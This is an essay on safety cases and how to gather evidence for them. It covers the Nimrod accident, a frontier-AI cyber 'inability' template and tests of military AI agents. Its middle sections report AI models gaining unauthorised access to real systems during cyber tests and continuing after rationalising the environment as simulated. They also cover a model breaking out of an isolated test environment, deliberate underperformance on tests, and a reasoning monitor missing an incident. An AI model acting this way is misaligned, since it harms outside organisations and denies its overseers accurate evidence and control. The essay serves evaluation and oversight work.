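Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself invites this kind of failure. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, engineers who set out to prove safety will notice the evidence that supports their goal and interpret the rest to fit. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that nobody may be able to write a safety case free of this bias.

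Leveson wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a model of how the parts of a system, including its human operators and managers, control one another. Analysts state the constraints that must hold to prevent an accident, then search for every way one of them could fail. For the Nimrod, a constraint might have been that fuel must never reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. Analysts would then have had to consider an overflow during refuelling, even though the valve and the duct were both working properly.

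Leveson reports that an STPA study of an American missile defence system found so many ways for it to launch by accident that testing and deployment were delayed by six months. In many of these cases, every component worked as its designers intended. This is good evidence that STPA finds hazards other analyses miss, though the report comes from the method's inventor and doesn't show that STPA reduces accidents.

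In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list on system safety, Leveson argues that a required process is not open to confirmation bias, because engineers follow it rather than choosing what to tell the regulator. That seems too optimistic. The Nimrod project team had a safety management plan and failed to follow it. People who do follow a process still have to decide when they have searched hard enough, and a team that believes its aircraft is safe will probably stop early.

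Haddon-Cave traced the Nimrod fire to design flaws up to 37 years old, and concluded that the best chance to find them was missed because the safety case was badly prepared. He later called safety cases "invaluable". Leveson's slides attribute a broader conclusion to his inquiry, that the use of safety cases was primarily responsible for the accident.

But Haddon-Cave largely agreed with Leveson about bias. He described military safety cases in general as "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which the writers argued that equipment was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and having the armed forces write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The government agreed to create a military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). *Clear,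 Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

Fallacies, as well as bias, can produce bad safety arguments. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues surveyed a few real safety arguments and listed the fallacies they found to help reviewers recognise others. The list includes ignoring available counter-evidence, as happened with the Nimrod leak records, and pseudo-precision, which fairly describes "once in a million flying hours". The sample was too small to establish how common fallacies are, but it showed that they occur in published safety cases.

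### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases reduce or increase accidents. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, who regulated British offshore platforms from 1991 to 2001, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. Wilkinson helped develop the British and Australian systems, so he has a stake in the answer, but he concedes that their benefit is also hard to prove.

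Major accidents are so rare that even a large effect of safety cases would be hard to detect. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. Over 20 years, it would average one major accident with safety cases and two without. But chance would give it a 26% probability of two or more accidents with safety cases, and a 41% probability of at most one without them. Other reforms also usually arrive at the same time as safety cases, as they did after Piper Alpha. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson explains that they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

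Most of the available evidence is therefore about what people think of the method. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the perceived benefits of safety cases by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that they improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The nine practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also found the approach useful, mainly for communicating and managing safety issues across disciplines. But people who write safety cases for a living are likely to think well of them, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case might have given similar answers in 2005.

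Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, point out that the same doubt applies to most safety activities. They take the risk of confirmation bias seriously but reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That objection is stronger for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe largely because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the case.

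### Recording the case against the system

Defenders of the method reply that engineers can build the search for danger into the safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that confirmation bias is a problem but argues that a good case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, engineers routinely look for defeaters as they build the argument and record how they resolved each one.

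A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. The table applies the routine to the false statement about fire suppression. The record in the table is invented, but the safety case did contain the statement, and the bay had no fire suppression system.

| Entry | Content |
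|---|---|
| Claim | If fuel catches fire in the bay, a suppression system will put the fire out |
| Evidence offered | A sentence in the hazard report |
| Defeater | The report cites no drawing or inspection, so the system may not exist |
| Check | An engineer opens the bay on three aircraft and finds no detector and no extinguisher |
| Resolution | The defeater stands. The team withdraws the claim and rates the hazard as catastrophic and uncontrolled |
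| Action | Crews stop refuelling in the air and using the duct in flight until the designers have separated fuel from heat |
| Kept on file | The original sentence, marked as false, with the date and the engineer's name |

The defeater is undercutting at first, because the missing citation doesn't prove that the system is missing. The inspection makes it rebutting. That inspection might take an afternoon, but somebody first has to treat the missing citation as a problem.

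The team keeps the false sentence on file because other claims may depend on it. If another engineer rated a nearby electrical fault as minor because they assumed the bay had an extinguisher, that rating is wrong too. A record of rejected evidence also makes it harder for a developer to run five tests and report only the three that went well.

Recording defeaters doesn't remove bias if the same people decide how to resolve them. The Nimrod project team considered H73 and resolved it by calling it tolerable. One remedy is to pay an independent party to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe. QinetiQ could sign a form without reading the reports, but it would almost certainly have had to read them to write a convincing case against the aircraft. Others could also have judged the quality of that case. Wilkinson says that British and Australian regulators provide this kind of challenge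 offshore, and that Leveson gives too little attention to their role.

The literature on frontier AI includes a proposal to review a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. That decision is weak evidence against the newer proposal, because the ministry was deciding whether to replace safety cases. An opposing case could be useful whatever its name, although it too lacks evidence that it prevents accidents.

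All these records could make a safety case even longer, and excessive length was the first of twelve shortcomings on Haddon-Cave's list. He suspected that some reports were long to justify the invoice, and he had seen argument diagrams that were yards long. The solution is probably to write a short report for the decision-maker, which leads with the worst hazards and the unresolved defeaters, and to keep the full record in a separate file that reviewers and operators can search.

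### Putting a number on the whole argument

Some researchers want to summarise a case by calculating how confident a reader should be in its top claim. They assign a confidence to each piece of evidence, then combine the values step by step up the argument. A decision-maker could then require, say, 95% confidence before approving a system.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two researchers at NASA, examined the proposed methods and found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results. Supporters had usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible, but Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

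Suppose, for example, that a safety case covers 20 hazards. Reviewers are 99% confident that the designers have controlled 19 of them, but only 10% confident about the last, a catastrophic fire. Averaging these values gives about 95%, which hides the low confidence about the fire. Multiplying them gives about 8%, which is a much better warning.

But the result of multiplication depends on how the hazards are grouped. If a careful author lists 100 hazards separately, at 99% each, the product is 37%. A less careful author who groups the same hazards into ten broad claims, also at 99% each, gets 90% for the same aircraft. Multiplication also treats the doubts as independent, but in the Nimrod's safety case, the failure to consult people who knew the aircraft undermined several claims at once. No formula can account for a hazard that was never listed.

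The chatbot example also multiplied two numbers, but each was an upper bound on a failure rate, calculated from test counts that a reader can check. A reviewer's 99% confidence in a claim usually isn't based on such counts. Bloomfield and Rushby do use probabilities in Assurance 2.0, alongside a check of the argument's logic and a list of remaining doubts. That seems a sensible compromise, because a rough number can help a team decide which claim needs more work, even if it is too unreliable to justify approving a system.

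### Language models as authors and reviewers

Reviewing a safety case thoroughly takes a great deal of reading. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. They list earlier projects in which language models drafted assurance cases, translated them into formal logic or suggested defeaters, and add an experiment on reviewing assurance cases.

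Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these to write instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models then reviewed several assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

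By late 2026, all four models were well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably do better. The experiment's three numerical measures were how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, so they do not show how many errors each model found or how many false alarms it raised. A stricter test would plant known errors in a safety case, such as a reference to a fire extinguisher that does not exist, and count both.

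In the Nimrod case, a model acting as reviewer could have read every report that QinetiQ left unread, counted the open hazards and, if it had the maintenance records, noticed that the safety case's leak rate was far too low. It could not have learned from the documents alone that the bay had no extinguisher, because the documents were wrong, so someone still had to look inside the aircraft.

Automated drafting carries a larger risk. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to produce, and a language model could write a similarly long and reassuring document in minutes. A model told to argue that a system is safe starts with the same bias that Leveson describes. Developers could instead ask one model for the safety case and another for objections, but they would need to show that the second model finds real faults, for example by testing it on old safety cases with errors that accidents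 later exposed.

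## A language model's cyber ability: turning test scores into an argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a safety case about a language model's ability to help with cyber attacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at the British government's AI Safety Institute, which later became the AI Security Institute. Their case is that the model is too weak to help an attacker much, which they call an inability argument. A month earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had sketched the same argument for dangerous capabilities in general. Most developers relied on this argument at the time, often without writing it down.

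By 2026, the strongest models had become too capable for this argument to work. The template is still useful because it lays out every step between a test score and a claim about risk, and a case that relies on safeguards needs many of the same steps.

### From the top claim to a test score

The top-level claim in the cyber case is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not quantify this claim because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk. They divided it into a claim about known kinds of attack and a claim about new kinds. Nobody can write a test for an unimagined attack, so for new kinds the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline in an emergency.

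For known kinds of risk, the developer describes scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. It tests the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It can't test on a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks, which are practical to run and should indicate how well the model would do in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a practice system and a computer can mark the answer. The developer then chooses the test settings, such as the model working alone or people working with and without its help, and records the scores.

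The case argues upwards from the scores, and each step can fail.

| Step | Inference | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| From scores to settings | A model that scored low can't do better in that setting | Testers drew out too little of its ability, or it held back because it recognised the test |
| From settings to proxy tasks | A model that does badly in the chosen settings will do badly however an attacker uses it | Attackers use it in a way that nobody tested |
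| From proxy tasks to scenarios | A model that does badly on the tasks will be little help against real systems | The tasks happen to be ones the model is bad at, or an average hides what it is good at |
| From scenarios to the top claim | A model that gives no serious help in the listed scenarios creates no unacceptable risk | The list misses a route to harm, perhaps because governments keep some attack methods secret |

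### One branch with invented numbers

In one of the template's scenarios, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, uses the model to find weaknesses in the computers of, say, a water company. The analyst has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the model does not raise the analyst to the level of an apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience in security.

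Suppose the developer collects 100 capture-the-flag problems and tries them on people first. Non-experts with internet search solve 12 on average, and apprentices solve 40. To leave a margin, the developer decides in advance that the model must solve fewer than 30. The model solves 14. If the problems are a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 22, so the result appears to be well below the limit.

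| Invented result | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 12 |
| Model, one attempt at each problem | 14 |
| Model, after ten more attempts at each unsolved problem | 27 |
| Developer's limit | 30 |
| Model, with the extra attempts and better software tools | 35 |
| Apprentices with internet search | 40 |

But an attacker with several weeks can try again. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving 20 of the 86 unsolved problems each time it tries one. Over ten attempts, its chance of solving each one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so it solves about 13 more and reaches 27. If better software tools add another eight, it reaches 35 and fails. The model itself hasn't changed, and its first score was low mostly because the testers had tried so little. Goemans and colleagues call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". They want testers to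 keep improving the instructions, the tools and the fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) until scores stop improving, at least when the scenario involves a sophisticated attacker.

Even if the testers do all this and the score stays at 14, the inference from the test problems to real systems could still fail. If 12 of the 14 solutions came from the 15 problems about one common type of software, the model solves 80% of problems of that type and hardly any others. An attacker can choose a water company that uses this software, so the 14% average is the wrong figure to use. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure gives testers a reason to pick tasks on which the model does poorly.

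Results also depend on whether a person works with the model. The analyst solves 12 problems alone and the model solves 14 alone. If these are all different problems, the two together can solve at least 26, and more if the analyst can correct the model's mistakes. Only an experiment with people can measure how many they solve together. Such experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would.

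Even if every inference so far holds, the scenarios are incomplete, because the template counts the model as helpful only if it raises an attacker to a higher skill level. An expert who uses the model to launch ten times as many attacks becomes much more dangerous without moving up a level. Goemans and colleagues list this as a gap for later work.

### Test problems in the training data

The model may also have seen the test problems and their answers during training. This would inflate its score, which makes an inability argument more conservative. If the model had memorised six of its 14 solutions, it would have solved only eight problems through its own ability, and the case that it is weak would be stronger.

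Memorised answers are a bigger problem when a developer compares two models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lets a developer skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already accepted. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences. Suppose the old model scored 30 but had memorised ten of the answers. A new model that solved 30 problems without memorised answers would appear equal to it, although the old model solved only 20 that way.

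The code distinguishes internal validity (whether a result is accurate within the test) from external validity (whether it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test). Memorised answers and too few attempts are failures of internal validity. The water company's software is a problem of external validity, and rerunning the same 100 problems would never reveal it.

### How models outgrew the claim

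In November 2025, a year after the template, the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyber attack run mainly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further attempts to misuse its Claude models, some for cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Attempts alone do not prove that a model is capable, since criminals might also try a weak one. Anthropic's own tests provide better evidence. In September 2026, the company published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cyber tests. The incidents involved four models and seven test runs. In each run, a single copy of the model worked for 10 to 34 hours.

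Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the targets were critical infrastructure, so the incidents do not directly disprove the claim about the water company. But it would be hard to argue that a model of this kind without safeguards gives a data analyst no serious help. Anthropic also builds cyber safeguards into its released models, which it would have little reason to do if it thought the models were too weak to matter.

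Goemans and colleagues name two arguments that can be used when the argument from inability fails. The control argument is that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing the harm, and the trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. For a 2026 model, the cyber claim might be that the released version, with its safeguards, gives attackers no unacceptable help, and that only vetted people can use the version without them. This claim needs evidence about how often the safeguards fail against determined attackers, who has access to the unguarded version, and how well the company protects the model from theft. The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

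Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyber misuse would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in a coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning would have led it to treat the environment as simulated.

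Three out of three is a small sample. A filter that misses 63% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching three in a row. The incidents also involved models pursuing a task testers had set, whereas a criminal would reword requests to get past the filter. The number of operations Anthropic disrupted isn't conclusive either, because nobody knows how many it failed to notice.

The evidence for trustworthiness is even weaker. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the worst incident, which had involved Claude Mythos 5. That model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyber attack. That is probably right, but a safety case about cyber misuse concerns users who ask for one.

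Access restrictions are now also part of the argument. After the incidents, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### The test environment as part of the evidence

One outside partner had built all the tests in which the four incidents occurred. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to approach.

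A report that described these as offline tests would have been wrong, like the Nimrod safety case's statement that a fire suppression system protected the bay. A model with internet access can look things up, so its score may be higher than it would be offline, and readers can't fairly compare it with the score of a model tested offline. The error also made the tests a hazard to other organisations.

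Anthropic had no reliable record of which tests had internet access, so it had to search for them. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought access was possible, and found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed them. The scan missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group that is investigating the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. If each result had included a measured record of its network access, a simple query could have listed the affected runs.

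A package should therefore describe the environment in as much detail as the model. The record should include:

- the networks and systems that the model could reach, as measured from inside the environment
- what the instructions told the model about its surroundings
- the systems that it had permission to approach
- the safeguards that testers had switched off
- who built the environment and who checked it

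Testers need to keep checking the isolation during the run, not just measure it once at the start. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Internet access can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers intentionally gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. An accurate record of the network would have shown no error in that test, so the reader would also need to know which actions the testers had permitted.

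### When a model thinks it is in a test

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform in a test, known as sandbagging, but they included it as a defeater for later models. A model that can solve 28 problems but deliberately fails half of them scores 14, and the confidence interval around 14 doesn't account for the hidden ability. Fine-tuning is one check, because it should push a model towards its real ability, but it can fail if the training examples are poor.

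The 2026 incidents involved a different confusion, in which models described the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

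A model that recognizes a test can therefore bias the results in either direction. It may hide an ability, which makes it look weaker, or take a risk it would avoid in the real world, which makes it look more dangerous. The newer models' rate of roughly 30% has this problem. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The rate doesn't show how often they would do the same on a real network, so Anthropic is cautious about it.

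A useful report would give the share of runs in which the model's output mentioned being in a test, and results from versions of the test that look more and less realistic. A low share would be only weak reassurance, since a model's written output does not show everything that affects its behaviour.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

A reader can check these inferences only if the developer describes its tests properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a standard for such descriptions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge but expect it to extend easily to cyber tests. Its checklist has 28 questions, some of which are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking. The questions cover the threat, the construction and marking of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the performance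 of people or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

In the invented example, a developer that followed STREAM would report the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of attempts, and how it had recruited the non-experts and apprentices. A reader who saw that the model had one attempt at each problem could ask how it would score with ten. Similarly, if the model scored 14 because its safeguards blocked most of the problems, it could be far more dangerous once somebody finds a way around them.

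McCaslin and colleagues also ask for information that developers have less reason to volunteer. A report should state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, whether the developer decided this in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the public report and show it to an independent body, which then publishes a statement.

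STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could answer all 28 of its questions even if the test was bad. None of them covers whether anyone confirmed that the environment was what the testers thought it was. After the 2026 incidents, it would be sensible to add a question about this.

### The model report under the EU code

European Union law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign it must show compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

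The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, obtaining access to models, requiring corrections and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

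Under the code, a developer must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but an interim version must still explain why the risks are acceptable.

| Subject | STREAM's checklist | The EU code's model report |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin, and when that reasoning would stop holding |
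| Safeguards | Which ones were active in the test | Risk with safeguards, compared with the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability |
| Examples | One test question with the model's response | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Human comparison | Who took part and how they performed, or why there was no comparison | Scores against human results, where applicable |
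| Outside evaluators | No question in the checklist | Their available reports, or the reason there were none |
| Reader | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where the risks make one necessary |

The code leaves the size of the safety margin to the developer, requiring only that it suit the risk and allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that people get around (European Commission, 2025). In the invented example, the margin is the ten problems between the limit of 30 and the apprentices' 40. An official could reasonably ask why ten is enough when extra attempts and better tools added 21.

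Random samples are better than an example the developer picks, but five are too few to reliably catch rare faults. If a fault affects one run in 100, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including it. They would almost certainly miss a handful of runs with an open internet connection among more than 100,000. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first needs a reason to suspect a fault.

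The code also sets standards for the tests. Testers must elicit the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, reduce the risk that the model deceives them, and try to defeat the safeguards the case depends on. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If the developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified, it can proceed without them but must count their absence as extra uncertainty.

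A developer has to update the report for its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities have not changed. It must update the report sooner if something seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, even if the model itself has not changed. The code's examples include new tools, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss with the same model or a similar one.

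## AI agents in military command: evidence that goes out of date

The EU code's six-monthly updates may be too slow for an AI agent with a memory, because what the agent stores affects how it later acts. Armed forces are starting to buy such agents for command and control, which means directing forces during a mission. In June 2026, the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised to test them rigorously throughout development and use.

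In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August, Ulysse Richard and colleagues ask how much testing can establish about these systems. They identify eight assumptions behind established test methods and conclude that agents weaken all of them.

### A review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO sources, and extracted 240 distinct practices. They sorted these by the stage of a system's life (component tests, tests of the integrated system and monitoring in service) and by eight dimensions of evaluation:

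- performance on the intended task
- speed, cost and other demands under load
- robustness to unusual or degraded inputs
- consistency between runs and over time
- differences between groups or conditions
- security
- safety
- the performance of people and the system together

They examined each method's assumptions about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they found through personal contacts.

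They didn't test any agents. They inferred their finding from how the methods work and how agents behave, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. Their paper is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask about a test report than as an assessment of any particular military system.

### Eight assumptions in four groups

| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
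|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Testers can divide its behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new actions as it works |
| The system can be specified | Testers know its inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The system can be specified | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | It can gain tools and subagents after approval |
| The system stays stable | Repeated runs are independent samples of one process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
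| The system stays stable | Results remain valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes without any declaration |
| The system stays stable | Its objective is fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| The system can be understood from its parts | Components behave together much as they did alone | Agents pass one another free-form text that no specification covers |
| The system can be supervised | An operator understands it and has the time and authority to step in | It acts quickly, and its behaviour shifts |

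In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that recommends how to reassign units proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the main force's screening unit one hour before the main force goes into action, which would leave the force exposed. A tester who sorts the agent's outputs into classes might put both proposals under "unit reassignment" and test only the harmless one. This is a failure of specification, because nobody defined the classes by what the commander had authorised.

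The second group concerns stability. Two headquarters staffs can give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither makes a mistake. Long tasks make this likely. If an agent has a 2% chance of making a different choice at each step, two runs of 50 steps have a 64% chance of diverging somewhere (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Both plans may be good, but a tester who saw only one would know little about the other.

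For the third group, three subagents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three are based on conflicting assumptions about where the same forces will be and when. The conflict appears only when the main agent combines the plans. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to one another, and the agent has replaced those conversations. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time alone. The experiment was about misuse, not military planning, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe on its own.

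Supervision becomes harder when the agent produces recommendations faster than officers can review them. At 200 an hour, an officer has 18 seconds to review each one. A 99% approval rate could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Testers could also plant bad recommendations during exercises, since an officer who approves 15 out of 20 planted errors is a poor safeguard. The paper doesn't assess methods for testing supervision, which would need experiments on people that its review didn't cover. Until there are criteria for good supervision, human oversight means only that an operator is present, with no evidence that the operator can control the agent.

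### How memory breaks the argument

In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships by combining reports from radar, aircraft, submarines and allies. When one watch of officers relieves another, the agent carries over both the picture and its own inferences, without distinguishing those inferences from observations.

Suppose testers ask this agent to identify 300 ships, starting each trial with an empty memory, and it gets them all right. By the rule of three, its error rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. On its third day at sea, it picks up a faint contact near a fishing ground and stores the label "fishing boat". The next watch inherits the label as a fact. Two days later the contact turns towards the group, and because of the stored label, the agent doesn't ask an aircraft to take a look, as it would have with an empty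 memory.

The 300 correct answers are still sound evidence about the agent that the testers examined. But the argument also depends on the agent at sea behaving like the one in the test, and its memory has made that doubtful. Nobody has changed the software, so the configuration records still show the approved version and nothing prompts a retest.

Freezing the memory would restore the match, but the agent could then no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next, which is what the memory is for. Fixed systems suit other uses better. MAA (2025), a notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft systems remain fixed during use and operate within a defined domain. Fixing an agent's model isn't enough, because the same model can act differently with a different memory.

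Testers can instead make memory part of the test. They might start some trials with a week of stored records, or change one remembered item while keeping everything else the same, and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory. Researchers have used such comparisons to show that accumulated memory changes agents' behaviour. To trace a fault that occurs in service, engineers also need to know where each remembered item came from, so the agent has to record the source when it stores the item. Richard and colleagues report that few systems do this.

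Correcting an error in an agent's memory also needs its own test. If an officer discovers that the "fishing boat" is a warship, changing the label may leave the error in a summary, a subagent's copy and tomorrow's patrol plan. Testers could plant a false item, correct it, and measure how long the correction takes to reach everything that depends on it. This resembles the recovery tests for other software agents, except that the damage is in the agent's stored information.

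### Narrower claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think narrower claims could be supported as the methods mature, and four of these claims are especially relevant to an evidence package.

In a bounded mission, the developer claims only that the agent is fit for a particular role in stated conditions, such as recommending supply routes in one region without the power to issue orders. Testers then sample from those conditions, as they do from a self-driving car's operating domain. But a military planner can't list everything an enemy might do in advance, the way a carmaker can list road types, speeds and weather. An enemy who learns where the tested conditions end also has a reason to push the agent past them.

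**Correctness over the whole sequence of actions.** An agent may rely on last week's readiness report and still recommend the right unit because nothing has changed since. A test of the final answer would pass the agent, but a review of each step would find the fault. Human reviewers are expensive, and automatic rules work only for events that somebody has defined. Language models can review more runs, but in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can also change when testers reword the marking instructions without changing the meaning. In another experiment, researchers rewrote agents' stated reasoning but not their actions, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Model judges are therefore better at choosing which runs a person should examine than at certifying an agent.

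A guard like the chatbot's dose filter can enforce constraints while the agent runs, for example by blocking any attempt to move a screening unit without a commander's approval. Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that the guard's rules have the properties they want. This works for precise rules, but "do not leave the main force exposed" is much harder to turn into code than a list of units that need approval. The guard should also count what it blocks. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a fault in the Boeing 787 in which software corrected misaligned packets of transponder data. Nobody monitored the correction routine during testing, so the developers didn't know how often it was needed or how long each recovery took.

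**Measured variation between runs.** Testers repeat a task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record how much the results vary. Without this baseline, they can't tell drift from chance. A drop from 27 successes in 30 runs in March to 24 in 30 in June could easily be chance. Testers need about 200 runs each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. Research on teams of agents has the same problem. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

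If testers compare each month only with the month before, an agent that loses one percentage point a month may never trigger an alarm, even though it loses 12 points in a year. Testers therefore also need a fixed reference, such as a frozen twin, a copy of the approved system with its original memory. The twin receives a sample of the same inputs as the agent in service. A growing difference between the two shows that the agent has changed, but not that it has become worse, because it should have information that the twin lacks. Even a change in priorities is ambiguous, because an agent that has reacted correctly to new intelligence can look the same from outside as one that has misunderstood the commander's intent.

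### Expiry dates, triggers and owners

Some of this evidence becomes available only once the agent is in service, so Richard and colleagues describe the decision to use an agent as a continuing one. They propose that evidence have defined expiry conditions and that someone be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. They don't provide a template, and the table shows an invented entry for the maritime agent.

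| Field | Entry (invented) |
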